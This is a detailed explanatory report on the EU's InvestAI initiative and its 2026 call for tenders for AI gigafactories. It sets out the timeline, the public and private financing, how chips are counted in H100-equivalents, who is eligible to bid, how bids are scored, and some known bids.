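# InvestAI and the EU's AI gigafactories: how they are to be financed, bid for and judged

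## From the Paris announcement to the call for tenders

The European Union uses the term "AI gigafactory" for a very large computing site for artificial intelligence that an industry-led consortium builds and runs with public support. None exists yet. The European Commission, the EU's executive, announced a plan for four in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, changed the law to provide for them in January 2026, and a call for tenders for up to seven sites opened on 30 July 2026. On 6 December 2026 the call was still open and no award had been reported.

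### Chips, training and inference

The main equipment of such a site is the AI accelerator, or AI chip, a processor designed for the calculations that train and run AI models. The best known are the graphics processors (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia; Google's TPU is another. An AI model consists of a great many numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. During training, the chips process huge amounts of text, images or other data, compare the model's output with the desired output, and adjust the parameters slightly each time. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips weeks or months, and the chips need connections fast enough for them to work as one machine.

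Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a narrower job. Inference is the use of the finished model to respond to a question or document. One request takes little computing, but a popular service receives requests day and night, and its operator can spread them over many machines in different places. The case for one huge site is therefore strongest for training, which was the Commission's initial focus.

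### EuroHPC JU and the AI factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) runs the competition. Through it, the EU and member countries, known as Participating States, pool money to buy supercomputers and give researchers, companies and public bodies time on them. It had put twelve machines into service by July 2026, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026). For the gigafactories, it will instead buy computing time and leave the machines to the consortium. Under the *Tender Specifications* (EuroHPC JU, 2026), it publishes the call, organises the evaluation, and signs and manages the contracts, acting as agent for the national authorities that pay alongside it.

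EuroHPC JU already oversees 19 AI factories. An AI factory is a publicly supported supercomputing centre that also offers AI services, with free help for start-ups and smaller firms. The most powerful is JUPITER in Germany, which EuroHPC JU rates at around 24,000 H100-equivalents. (One H100-equivalent is the performance of a single Nvidia H100, and a newer chip counts as several.) A gigafactory must have at least three to four times the AI chips of the most powerful AI factory. In the call, this becomes a minimum of 75,000 H100-equivalents for a medium-scale site and 100,000 for a large one. Public bodies lead the AI factories, whereas a gigafactory is a business that has to find paying customers, including the EU and the member states.

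### Four sites for training

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, launched InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment, on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The total included a new €20 billion European fund for AI gigafactories. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the fund was to finance four gigafactories, each with around 100,000 latest-generation AI chips, about four times as many as in the AI factories then under construction. The gigafactories would be "specialised in training the most complex, very large, AI models".

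The Commission's reasons were that breakthroughs in fields such as medicine and science would require models of that size, and that only the biggest companies could reach the necessary computing power on their own. Von der Leyen called the scheme "akin to a CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund jointly. The comparison suits a training machine rather well, since such a machine is an exceptional instrument that is too expensive for any one user and that many take turns using. But the plan soon moved towards a commercial computing service, which the comparison suits less well.

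On 9 April 2025 the Commission adopted the AI Continent Action Plan, a programme covering computing, data, skills and the use of AI in industry. Its main aim for computing was to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The plan made gigafactories the top tier of that expansion, above the AI factories, and changed their planned number from four to "up to five".

At about the same time, the purpose of the gigafactories widened to include running models as well as training them. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories* (2025), a set of draft slides for its Governing Board dated 22 May, gave the goal as European leadership in "large-scale AI development, training and inference". Each site would still have more than 100,000 AI chips and be able to train models with tens of trillions of parameters. The argument for the sites also shifted slightly, from the February announcement's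 emphasis on access for smaller companies towards global competition and strategic autonomy in science and critical industries.

### The expressions of interest

In April 2025 EuroHPC JU also opened an informal call for expressions of interest in building such sites, which closed on 20 June. The Commission counted 76 responses (some later accounts give 77), proposing 60 sites in 16 member states. Together the respondents planned to acquire at least 3 million latest-generation AI chips. That minimum averages about 50,000 chips per proposed site, half the number the Commission had described in Paris, so many proposals may have fallen short of a gigafactory as first defined.

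Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, put the proposals' total investment at more than €230 billion over three to five years, in remarks relayed by the blog Awesome Capital in *EU to open call for AI gigafactories in early 2026* (2025). She called the number of proposals "immense".

The €230 billion is best read as a measure of interest under favourable assumptions, because the responses of June 2025 bound no one, not even to bid later. A tender is an offer at a stated price, which the buyer can accept and turn into a contract. When the respondents wrote, there were no contract terms to accept and no public budget to bid for. They sent in project ideas, possible partners and a first view of technical and financial feasibility, during what EuroHPC JU described as a "non-binding exploratory phase". Registering required little and could bring a meeting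 with the Commission and the European Investment Bank, the EU's own lending institution, so even a moderately interested company had good reason to respond.

The regulation of January 2026 also uses the phrase "call for expression of interest" for the formal competition, which opened in July 2026 as a call for tenders. Bids in that competition do lead to contracts.

Von der Leyen still treated the response as a mandate. In her September 2025 State of the Union address, quoted in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), she called it "overwhelming" and said the sites would help start-ups "develop, train, and deploy" their models. Deployment means inference, so the Commission's most prominent speech of the year now included the broader purpose.

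### A legal basis, and a late call

EuroHPC JU had told its board in May 2025 to expect the official call in the last quarter of that year. Before the call could go out, the EU had to amend the law that governs EuroHPC JU, and the member states had to find money.

On 4 December 2025 the Commission signed a memorandum of understanding with the European Investment Bank on developing gigafactories. Such a memorandum records an intention to cooperate but does not commit the bank to lend to any site. At the signing, Virkkunen promised the call for early 2026.

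The Council adopted Regulation 2026/150 on 16 January 2026. It extended EuroHPC JU's mandate to gigafactories and to further work on quantum technologies, and set out how the selection would work. EuroHPC JU and national authorities would jointly procure computing time. EuroHPC JU's Governing Board would choose the consortia, with help from independent experts and an accredited financial institution. The regulation also allowed public support as a contribution to construction costs.

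The regulation required a member state that wanted a site on its territory to promise its share of the money before the call opened, and this had a large effect on the calendar. In its answers to frequently asked questions, written when the call was due in "February 2026 or later", EuroHPC JU explained that the requirement would let every bidder know in advance which countries were paying. A state that had not yet passed its 2026 budget could give a provisional promise and replace it with a firm one six weeks before bids closed. All the paying states also had to sign a joint procurement agreement, and EuroHPC JU thought February 2026 was a realistic date for signing it.

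The call was not ready in February, and on 16 June 2026 EuroHPC JU was still briefing companies on terms that its *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) labelled "preliminary and non-binding". By the time the call appeared, eighteen member states, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, had signed the agreement, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

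### What the call of July 2026 asks for

The call covers up to seven sites. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four medium-scale sites (Lot 1) and three large-scale sites (Lot 2). Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* connects the increase to seven sites with the strong interest shown in 2025. EuroHPC JU expects the sites to be in at least seven member states. A consortium may split one gigafactory across several locations or countries, provided that at least one location reaches full scale.

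There are now more sites, but the call requires less computing power at each than the Commission announced in Paris. The February 2025 figure was 100,000 latest-generation chips per site. The call asks for the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at a large site and 75,000 at a medium one. The H100 dates from 2022, and a newer chip counts as several units, so a consortium can qualify with far fewer than 100,000 physical chips. EuroHPC JU stresses that the H100 is only a yardstick and that bidders should install the most advanced hardware on the market.

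The sites will also start small. The news service Agence Europe reported that a Lot 1 site needs only about 25,000 chips in Phase 1, as many as Europe's most powerful AI factory has now, and reaches 75,000 in Phase 2. Public money for Phase 2 depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which begins in 2028.

EuroHPC JU now defines a gigafactory as a facility that can support very large AI models at every stage, from initial development to inference for large numbers of users. The consortium has to offer cloud services that many customers can use at once, with storage, software tools and secure access. The older description of gigafactories as training facilities still appears in the headline of Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

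The Commission's central reason by this point was sovereignty, which in the call means the EU's ability to master key technologies and keep control of the sites. The Commission reasons that companies and public administrations will move their most sensitive work to a gigafactory only if they are certain that their data and models will stay under their own control and outside the reach of foreign law. This argument applies to the daily running of AI at least as much as to training. The Commission probably has a commercial motive too, though it leaves this mostly implicit. A site that has to cover its own costs benefits from the steady income of inference, since few European customers train very large models and those that do need the chips for only part of the year.

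### The timetable on 6 December 2026

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. The Commission and EuroHPC JU have since moved the deadline three times, and the two lots now close on different days.

| Deadline for bids | Lot 1 (four medium-scale sites) | Lot 2 (three large-scale sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Call of 30 July 2026 | 12 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| October extension | 3 December 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
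| November extensions | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

The October change came "after receiving no bids", according to the Spanish-language headline of Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is less serious than it sounds, because the report appeared on 22 October, three weeks before the deadline, and consortia with billions at stake seldom file early.

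On 5 November, on the page for its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), EuroHPC JU announced that the extra time for Lot 1 would let all member states complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. The need for these commitments had already helped to delay the opening of the call. Many national parliaments vote on the coming year's budget in December, before the new February deadline. For technical reasons, EuroHPC JU also discarded all drafts and bids then in its system, for both lots, and asked bidders to resubmit.

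The EuroHPC JU notice of 5 November still gave 3 December as the deadline for Lot 2, the competition for large sites. On 30 November, the news agency Europa Press reported that the deadline had been extended to 30 December to give bidders more time to prepare their proposals, in a report carried by El Derecho as *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

El Derecho also reports that the Commission still plans to make awards in early 2027 and begin the first construction that year. This is tight but possible for Lot 2 and looks optimistic for Lot 1, because the original timetable left roughly two to four months between bids and awards, and the same interval after 4 February would end between April and June. The selected sites must begin operating within 18 months of the signing of the contracts. A consortium that signs in mid-2027 would have to open its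 site at Phase 1 size by the end of 2028, almost four years after the Paris announcement.

At least one prospective bidder for Lot 2 is known, a Spanish consortium of the national government, the government of Catalonia, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. As of 6 December, no report had appeared that it or anyone else had submitted a bid.

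## Financing a site: who pays, when and on what conditions

A consortium that wins a gigafactory contract pays to build the site. Once the site opens, the EU and the member states pay for computing time. Most of the large sums attached to the programme are therefore private money that has yet to be raised, and most of the public money depends on the EU's next long-term budget.

### The €200 billion and the €20 billion fund

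Three quarters of InvestAI's €200 billion was a private pledge. The day before von der Leyen's speech in Paris, the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of investors and companies brought together by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, announced that its investors were earmarking €150 billion for AI in Europe over five years. In her speech, von der Leyen welcomed the pledge and said InvestAI would top it up with €50 billion. The investors still decide what to finance, and no gigafactory consortium has a claim on their money.

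Little of the €50 billion was new public money. The Commission said its first contributions would come from programmes already in the EU budget: Digital Europe for digital technology, Horizon Europe for research, and InvestEU, which guarantees investments. Member states could add money from their cohesion funds, which are EU regional aid. The Commission also spoke of "mobilising" the total, which in EU finance usually covers both a public guarantee and the loans and private investment it attracts.

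The €20 billion gigafactory fund was to have layers with different levels of risk, and the EU budget would reduce the other partners' risk. In such a fund, one layer takes the first losses. If public money covered the first €2 billion, for instance, a pension fund in a safer layer would lose nothing until the fund had lost a tenth of its value.

The call's budget contains no such fund. Three months after Paris, the draft slides in the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *AI Gigafactories State of Play & Way Forward* (2025) already described an "InvestAI Facility" that was only a "coordination framework" for arranging loans and equity one project at a time under InvestEU. The €20 billion figure now refers to the private investment that the Commission hopes the call will attract. The name InvestAI has also changed in use, and in November 2026 five companies preparing a Nordic-Baltic bid described it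 as a plan to raise €30 billion, as Stan (2026) reported in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*.

### What the €30 billion consists of

The €30 billion combines up to €10 billion of public money with at least €20 billion of private investment, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. The EU would provide half of the public money and the states the other half. The ABC News headline *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) attributes all the public money to the EU, but the EU's share would be at most €5 billion, of which it has committed €1 billion.

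The EU has committed €1 billion from its budget that ends in 2027. The states must at least match it, so about €2 billion of the €30 billion is public money for the first phase. The EU's other €4 billion is an estimate for the years after 2027. That is about as much as all the EU funding EuroHPC JU gets from its three current programmes, which it put at €4.1 billion in its June 2026 information session.

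EuroHPC JU's tender specifications divide the EU money as follows. The states have to provide at least the same again.

| EU contribution | Lot 1 (medium site) | Lot 2 (large site) |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Phase 2, per site | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| IT CAPEX needed to draw the full Phase 1 sum | €0.59 billion | €1.18 billion |
| IT CAPEX needed to draw the full sum for both phases | €2.94 billion | €5.88 billion |
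| Maximum for all sites in the lot | €2 billion | €3 billion |

The two rows on IT CAPEX follow from a rule that the EU may pay no more than 17% of a site's IT CAPEX in each phase, even if the sum in the table is higher. IT CAPEX covers the chips, memory, storage and network, the racks with their cooling and power supply, and the software needed to run them. It excludes the building, site preparation, general utilities and all running costs.

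The cap makes the full €1 billion hard to reach for a large site. The consortium would need to buy €5.88 billion of computing equipment, while EuroHPC JU's rough estimate for developing, deploying and operating a whole site is "at least EUR 4–5 billion". A consortium that spent an entire €5 billion budget on equipment would qualify for €850 million. The EU will therefore probably spend less than its €5 billion maximum unless the consortia build well above the minimum size.

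The €30 billion seems to cover only equipment, since 17% of it is €5.1 billion, almost exactly the EU's maximum contribution. If the Commission calculated it that way, buildings and running costs would be extra.

### Buying time instead of equipment

Open Future explains that Regulation 2026/150 allowed two forms of support. The EU and the states could pay part of the cost of the computing equipment, or make an equivalent contribution by guaranteeing to buy computing time. In answers written before the call, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking said that bidders would be free to choose between the two. Payment towards equipment would come upfront, while payment for computing time, known as the off-take model, would be spread over about five years, the usual period for writing off such machines. Either way, the public funders would receive a share of the site's capacity for five years.

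The call kept only the off-take model, on terms that look less generous than those in the earlier answers. EuroHPC JU had planned to make the purchases larger than an equivalent equipment payment, to cover the consortium's cost of capital while it waited to be paid. It had also mentioned payment in advance against a bank guarantee. The call's budget rules set the contribution at the lower of the fixed sum and 17% of IT CAPEX, with no addition for the delay. At the June information session, EuroHPC JU described quarterly payments for services already delivered.

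The public side prudently pays nothing for a site that never opens. The consortium has to finance construction and bear any overrun. In exchange, it gets a contract with a reliable customer, which it can show to a bank. The tender specifications call the public authorities a "strategic anchor customer", meaning a large buyer whose long commitment makes the project easier to finance.

The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood finds that the gigafactories look more like a public subsidy for private enterprise than a traditional EU-funded public resource. He points to the split of capital costs, with 17% from the EU, 17% from the states and 66% from the consortium. His criticism is weakened by the off-take model, under which the public side buys a service instead of paying for equipment that the consortium keeps. The specifications include a request for "exceptional volume discounts" on that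 service, so whether the consortium receives a subsidy depends mostly on the price. The consortium must also raise the whole cost of Phase 1 at the start, so the 66% figure understates its initial outlay.

### One large site in numbers

A Lot 2 consortium that wants the full €200 million from the EU in Phase 1 has to spend about €1.18 billion on computing equipment. At the minimum size for that phase, 40,000 H100-equivalents, this is roughly €29,000 per H100-equivalent. A consortium that equipped its site for €20,000 per H100-equivalent would spend €800 million on the minimum and could draw only €136 million. It would have to install more machines to get the full €200 million.

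If national governments match the EU's money, public buyers pay €400 million over five years, or €80 million a year. That is 8–10% of the estimated €4–5 billion cost of the whole site. After the contract, the first payment may take as long as 18 months plus the first quarter of service.

The public payments are spread over five years, so they are worth less than the same sum paid upfront. If the consortium's cost of capital is 10% a year (an assumption, like the other round figures in this example), they are worth about €300 million on the day the site opens. A bank is unlikely to lend more than that against the public contract alone. The remaining €870 million or so for equipment has to come from shareholders or from loans backed by other customers' contracts. That figure excludes the building and the grid connection.

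To recover €1.18 billion in five years with a 10% return, the site has to earn about €310 million a year after paying for electricity, staff and the building. Even if the whole €80 million from public buyers went towards this, other customers would have to contribute €230 million a year, almost three times as much. In practice their share would be higher, because some of the public money would pay for the electricity and support that public users need.

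If a full site cost €5 billion and lenders covered 60%, they would provide €3 billion and shareholders €2 billion. If €4 billion of the cost were IT CAPEX, public purchases over both phases could reach €1.36 billion, a little over a quarter of the site's total cost. Only €400 million of those purchases would be made in Phase 1.

### The European Investment Bank Group

Some of the capital that the call counts as private may come from public banks. The European Investment Bank can lend to a consortium, and the European Investment Fund, which belongs to the same group, can put equity into investment funds that take a stake in one. According to the slides of May 2025, the group would do both, attract other investors and advise consortia on how to make their projects suitable for bank loans. InvestEU would cover part of the risk with a guarantee from the EU budget.

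A loan from the European Investment Bank reduces what the consortium has to borrow elsewhere, but not its total debt. The slides counted finance from the bank's group, and from the national promotional banks that many states own, towards the consortium's share of at least 65% of the equipment cost. This was sensible because these banks have to recover their money, but it means that €20 billion of "private" investment could include a good deal of public lending. The European Investment Bank can still turn down any site under the terms of its memorandum with the Commission.

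### National money and its limits

EU State aid rules restrict national support that favours particular companies, and a government normally needs the Commission's approval before it pays such support. The gigafactory scheme is designed to keep the states' matching money outside those rules. EuroHPC JU selects the winners and the states take no part in the evaluation, so the choice of company is not legally theirs. For the same reason, EuroHPC JU warned the states against limiting their money to consortia that build in a single country.

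This arrangement covers national money only up to the amount the EU contributes. If the states backing a site offer more, they can agree to reduce their shares or spend the excess on additional computing time, subject to State aid rules. A rich state therefore cannot secure a bigger site simply by outspending the others.

When the call opened, Agence Europe listed the states behind each lot. In Lot 1, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland were "participating", and Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Sweden were "contributing". Lot 2 had Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain. The participating states are probably those hoping to host a full-size site. If so, there are five for the four medium sites and five for the three large ones. A state with no winning site on its territory owes nothing, although it may still buy computing time elsewhere.

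France promised to order €100 million of computing capacity from a site in France for its public administrations, including research and hospitals. This equals the Phase 1 match for a medium site. In June 2026 Portugal approved up to €200 million for the first stage of a site at Sines, part of a project that its government values at around €4 billion. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) adds an equal sum from EuroHPC JU, for a total of €400 million.

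Portugal may not get the EU's full €200 million, because it is bidding together with Spain and the money is for a whole project, however many countries share it. If both countries had a full-size site, each site would receive half. If one site were smaller, EuroHPC JU would divide the money in proportion to the number of chips at each site. For example, a site with 10,000 chips would get €40 million if the other had 40,000. The same rule would apply to the Nordic-Baltic group, which plans sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, but the group would have only €100 million of EU money to share in Phase 1.

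Not all the national money has to be new. EuroHPC JU told states that they could use cohesion funds, or what remained of their allocations from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. To use the recovery money, a state had to amend its recovery plan and complete the planned measures by 31 August 2026, only a month after the call opened.

At the June session, EuroHPC JU said that national commitments would be indicative at first and would become binding six weeks before bids closed. For Lot 2, the commitments were due to become binding on 22 October, based on the 3 December deadline that applied until the last extension. For Lot 1, the date is 24 December.

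### Where the financing can fail

If a national contribution is missing, a site can lose the EU's money as well, because the call requires the states to match the EU's sum in full. Several states can provide the missing amount together, for example with €120 million from one and €80 million from another.

Phase 2 is the larger uncertainty because its €4 billion depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which the Commission proposed in July 2025. Every member state must agree to the budget, and the European Parliament must consent to it. Governments had aimed to settle it by the end of 2026, and Open Future noted that they had not yet agreed when the call opened. Agreement on the total would not release the €4 billion, because the EU would still have to adopt the spending programmes, set up a successor to EuroHPC JU and approve the money each year. The current budget began in January 2021, but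 the Council did not adopt EuroHPC JU's present founding regulation until that July.

Without Phase 2 money, a large site could stay at 40,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 1.7 times the capacity of the AI factory JUPITER, but well short of the call's definition of a gigafactory. The consortium could expand at its own expense, but it would then need even more commercial customers. If it receives the money, it has up to 12 months to complete the expansion and may not charge more per unit of computing performance than it offered in its original bid.

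A consortium can also win the competition and then fail to reach financial close, the point at which lenders and shareholders have signed and the money is available. Banks will want to see permits, a grid connection and contracts with paying customers. The consortium has 18 months from signing the public contract to open the site, whether or not these are ready. Markus Kemper, head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce and Industry, said bureaucracy was his reservation about investing in Portugal, according to The Portugal Brief. A delay after the machines arrive would leave €1.18 billion of equipment idle. At a 10% cost of capital, that costs about €118 million a year, more than the public buyers would pay for a year's use of the equipment.

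## Preparing a bid and scoring it

The country a consortium chooses largely determines which kind of site it can bid for. Under the plan in EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), each state commits money to only one of the two lots, so a consortium that wants to build in France competes for a medium-scale site, while a consortium that wants to build in Germany competes for a large one. The consortium decides how much computing to offer and at what price, and both affect its score.

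### Size and power

| Minimum | Lot 1 (medium site) | Lot 2 (large site) |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 capacity, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Phase 2 capacity, including Phase 1 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Phase 1 IT load (indicative) | 15–30 MW | 20–50 MW |
| Phase 2 IT load | 120 MW | 150 MW |

The IT load is the electrical power available for the computing equipment. EuroHPC JU rejects any bid that lacks credible and binding plans to reach the minimum capacity in both phases. The Phase 1 plan must be complete, with firm prices, but the Phase 2 plan can be less detailed because nobody yet knows which chips will be available.

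In either lot, if a consortium spreads its project over several sites, one of them must reach 75,000 units by itself. A bid that covers several countries may have only one site per country. EuroHPC JU gives the example of 75,000 chips in one country and 50,000 in another, which together qualify for Lot 2.

Such a bid might still score badly for scale, because an annex to the EuroHPC JU specifications counts only full-scale sites towards those points. That would leave the example with 75,000 units, below the 100,000 at which the points for Lot 2 begin. But the instructions for the application form seem to count every site eligible for public money. A consortium with a smaller second site would do well to ask EuroHPC JU which sites count, which it can do until seven days before the deadline.

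### How EuroHPC JU counts chips

EuroHPC JU converts every chip into H100-equivalents with an index that it calculates from the maker's specifications. For each of seven number formats, from 32-bit down to 4-bit, it combines the chip's calculation speed (C) with a limit set by how fast its memory can deliver data (M):

P = 1 / (1/C + 1/M)

P is always lower than the smaller of the two, so fast arithmetic does little to raise P for a chip with slow memory. The chip's overall performance is a weighted sum over the seven formats, and the index is that sum divided by the H100's 501.08. Bidders must accept the method as binding.

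On this scale, an H100 counts as 1.00, a chip in Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 (a rack of 72 linked chips) as 4.55, and one in the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 as 7.26. A large site must have at least 100,000 units, which takes about 22,000 GB300 chips or 13,800 Vera Rubin chips. About 5,500 Vera Rubin chips would be enough for Phase 1.

The index probably overstates how well new chips train models. The two 4-bit formats carry 22.5% of the weight, and the H100 has no native 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's published figures for the other five formats reproduce the H100's baseline almost exactly, so the H100 seems to score zero on the 4-bit formats. Newer chips score points there, but operators use 4-bit arithmetic mostly for inference. For training at higher precision, newer chips that total 100,000 units on the index may therefore provide less computing power than 100,000 H100s.

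In Paris, the Commission announced 100,000 latest-generation chips per site. If it meant the GB200 systems that Nvidia was then starting to ship, which have an index of 3.44, those chips would equal 344,000 units. With Vera Rubin chips, they would equal 726,000. The minimum for a large site is 100,000 units, which is 29% of the first figure and 14% of the second. In the Commission's defence, it also described the sites as about four times the size of the AI factories then under construction, and 100,000 units is about four times the capacity of JUPITER. The call keeps that ratio but requires far fewer new chips than the Commission announced.

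EuroHPC JU stresses that the H100 is only a yardstick, which is a fair answer to the charge that Europe is ordering chips from 2022. It adds that it sets no upper limit on the size of a site and intends its criteria to reward the latest technology. This is less convincing, because the points for scale stop at 200,000 units in Lot 2, or about 27,500 Vera Rubin chips, and the EU pays nothing extra for a site that outgrows its funding cap. A newer chip also earns no more scale points per unit. It helps a bid by offering the same performance at a lower price and by earning technical marks for up-to-date equipment.

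The power requirement seems to date from an earlier way of counting. For a large site, 150 MW works out at 1.5 kW per unit, roughly what a real H100 draws with its share of the server and cooling. AMD's MI455X, another chip on EuroHPC JU's list, draws 2.5 kW and counts as 6.80 units. About 14,700 of them would meet the minimum and draw 37 MW. Even with other equipment, such a site would probably use well under 150 MW. EuroHPC JU accepts a lower IT load if the bidder can justify it. A consortium that secures the full 150 MW has enough power to double its capacity.

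### Who may lead and operate a site

Every consortium needs a coordinator, which leads the project and deals with EuroHPC JU. The coordinator must be incorporated in the EU and controlled by EU entities and citizens. When assessing control, EuroHPC JU considers majority ownership as well as veto rights, the board's make-up, and commercial or financial ties that could give an outsider decisive influence. The hosting entity, which runs the site, only has to be established in a member state.

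Other partners may come from 64 countries and territories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. A foreign company can therefore contribute money, equipment or expertise but cannot lead.

Staff of the coordinator or the hosting entity must do the core work, such as running the hardware and cloud software, inside the EU. The consortium may not subcontract this work to companies established outside the EU. Operational data, including logs and metadata, must also stay in the EU and under the law of a member state, with an exception for global anchor customers.

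A public governance body representing the Commission and the states paying for the site oversees each gigafactory. The consortium needs the body's approval to make any substantial change to the site's ownership, finances or legal structure, or to admit users from third countries who raise security concerns. The body can in effect block a sale, and lenders and shareholders will have to allow for that.

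The requirements for experience are modest. The partners need a combined average turnover of more than €200 million a year. In the last three years, they must have built and operated a data centre of at least 5 MW, a thirtieth of the power of a large gigafactory, and earned €5 million from AI computing services. EuroHPC JU prefers the partners to set up a joint company for the project. Any such company must exist before the bidding deadline.

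### The thresholds

The evaluation has two parts. In Part 1, EuroHPC JU scores the quality of the bid, weighting technical quality at 40%, potential impact at 20% and financial feasibility at 40%. Five to seven independent technical experts advise on technical quality and potential impact. Three to six specialists from an accredited financial institution examine whether banks would lend to the project and whether it could survive without continuing subsidies.

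A bid needs 60 marks out of 100 under each of the three headings. Each criterion also has its own minimum, between half and two thirds of its marks, so a single weakness can eliminate a strong bid. Power infrastructure, for example, carries 8 of the 100 technical marks, and a bid that earns only 4 fails. The bidder is expected to show grid agreements for the full Phase 2 load and backup power for 48–72 hours. This is likely to be harder than meeting the minimum number of chips, because a consortium can order chips from abroad but must get its grid connection locally.

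### From quality to a final score

Part 2 turns the result into a ranking with the formula:

Final score = 0.5 X1 + 0.25 X2 + 0.25 X3

X1 is the quality score from Part 1. Half of X2 depends on the number of H100-equivalents and half on the services for public users. These services include a managed platform where specialists train and adapt models, and ready-made AI tools for public bodies and small firms without specialists.

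X3 depends on price. The consortium quotes an hourly price per chip for each level of service, and EuroHPC JU divides it by the chip's index. A GB300 chip at €4.55 an hour and a Vera Rubin chip at €7.26 would both come to €1 per index unit. The combined price weights the platform and the ready-made tools equally in Lot 1, and at 60% and 40% in Lot 2. The cheapest bid gets 100 points, and every other bid gets the lowest price divided by its own price, multiplied by 100.

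The thresholds narrow the differences in quality between the bids that survive:

| Part of the bid | Maximum in the final score | Largest possible gap between two bids that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Technical quality | 20 | 8 |
| Potential impact | 10 | 4 |
| Financial feasibility | 20 | 8 |
| Scale | 12.5 | 10 |
| Services | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Price | 25 | depends on the lowest price |

Quality makes up half of the final score, but two passing bids can differ by at most 20 points on it. They can differ by up to 22.5 points on scale and services, before counting price.

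### A large site in points

A Lot 2 bid might get 80 points in Part 1, offer the minimum capacity in both phases, get 40 of the 50 points for services and have a price 20% above the lowest. Its 80 points for quality would contribute 40 to the final score. It would get 5 points for scale in each phase, which with the 40 for services would make X2 50 and contribute 12.5. X3, the price score, would be 83.3 and contribute 20.8. The final score would be 73.3.

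For Phase 2 of a large site, the points for scale are 0.0002 × A − 15, where A is the total number of units. Raising A from 100,000 to 200,000 increases these points from 5 to 25, which raises the final score by 5, to 78.3. Matching the lowest price would raise it by about 4 more.

The criterion on EU added value and technological sovereignty is worth at most 6 points in the final score. It carries 60 of the 100 marks for impact, impact is a fifth of Part 1, and Part 1 is half of the total. Since a bid needs at least 35 of the 60 marks to pass, a consortium can gain at most 2.5 points on this criterion over a rival that also passes. It could gain as much by promising another 50,000 units in Phase 2. Sovereignty also affects the technical marks for security and the supply chain, so its full weight is somewhat greater. Even so, on a large part of what the Commission calls its central aim, bidders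 mostly have to meet a minimum standard.

Extra capacity earns points faster in Phase 1, where going from 40,000 to 70,000 units adds 5 points to the final score, the same as adding 100,000 units in Phase 2. At an assumed €20,000 per unit, the Phase 1 increase costs €600 million and the Phase 2 increase costs €2 billion. But the consortium must install the Phase 1 equipment within 18 months of signing, while it has to carry out the Phase 2 expansion only if the EU finds the money. A bidder can therefore earn 5 points for an expansion it may never have to build. The financial experts can mark down an implausible expansion, though they concentrate on Phase 1.

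All this matters only if bids have to compete. If no more than three Lot 2 bids pass, and their host states have the money, all of them can win. If more pass, EuroHPC JU keeps those it doesn't select on a reserve list for 12 months, which it can extend by another 12.

The experts' scores may not decide the outcome. The executive director of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking can suggest departures from their ranking, and the Governing Board makes the final selection. The Participating States have seats on that board, although the Joint Undertaking said before the call that member states would have no role in evaluation or selection.

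### Delivery and the host state's money

A consortium chooses its opening date in its bid, within the 18 months the call allows. Public payments run for five years from when the site passes a technical audit, and the 12 months for the expansion begin when the Phase 2 money becomes available.

The framework contract lasts six and a half years, which could make Phase 2 short. If a consortium signed in mid-2027 and the money for Phase 2 arrived in mid-2029, the expansion would be due by mid-2030 and the contract would end at the end of 2033. The public buyers would then have about three and a half years to use the larger site, unless the contracts for Phase 2 ran longer.

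The consortium also carries much of the risk that computing gets cheaper. For later contracts, EuroHPC JU keeps a fifth of the original price per unit fixed and adjusts the rest for inflation and the cloud rental prices of AI chips. If rental prices halved and there were no inflation, the public price per unit would fall by 40%, but the consortium's debts would stay the same.

A bid cannot win without money from the host state, however high its score. EuroHPC JU admits a bid only if that state has made a formal commitment, and can select it only if the money for Phase 1 is firm. A state may also restrict its support to the best bid on its territory. For example, if two Italian consortia came first and second in Lot 2 and Italy had money for only one, the second would lose its place to a lower-ranked bid from another country. In a multi-country bid, each host state must make its own commitment.

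### The Iberian and Nordic-Baltic bids

At least two groups have made their plans public. The Spanish consortium includes Telefónica, ACS, Santander and SETT, the national government's technology investment company, according to Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). The Catalan government proposed a site at Móra la Nova, near Tarragona, on the day the call opened, Europa Press reported in *La Generalitat presenta la candidatura de gigafactoría de IA* (2026).

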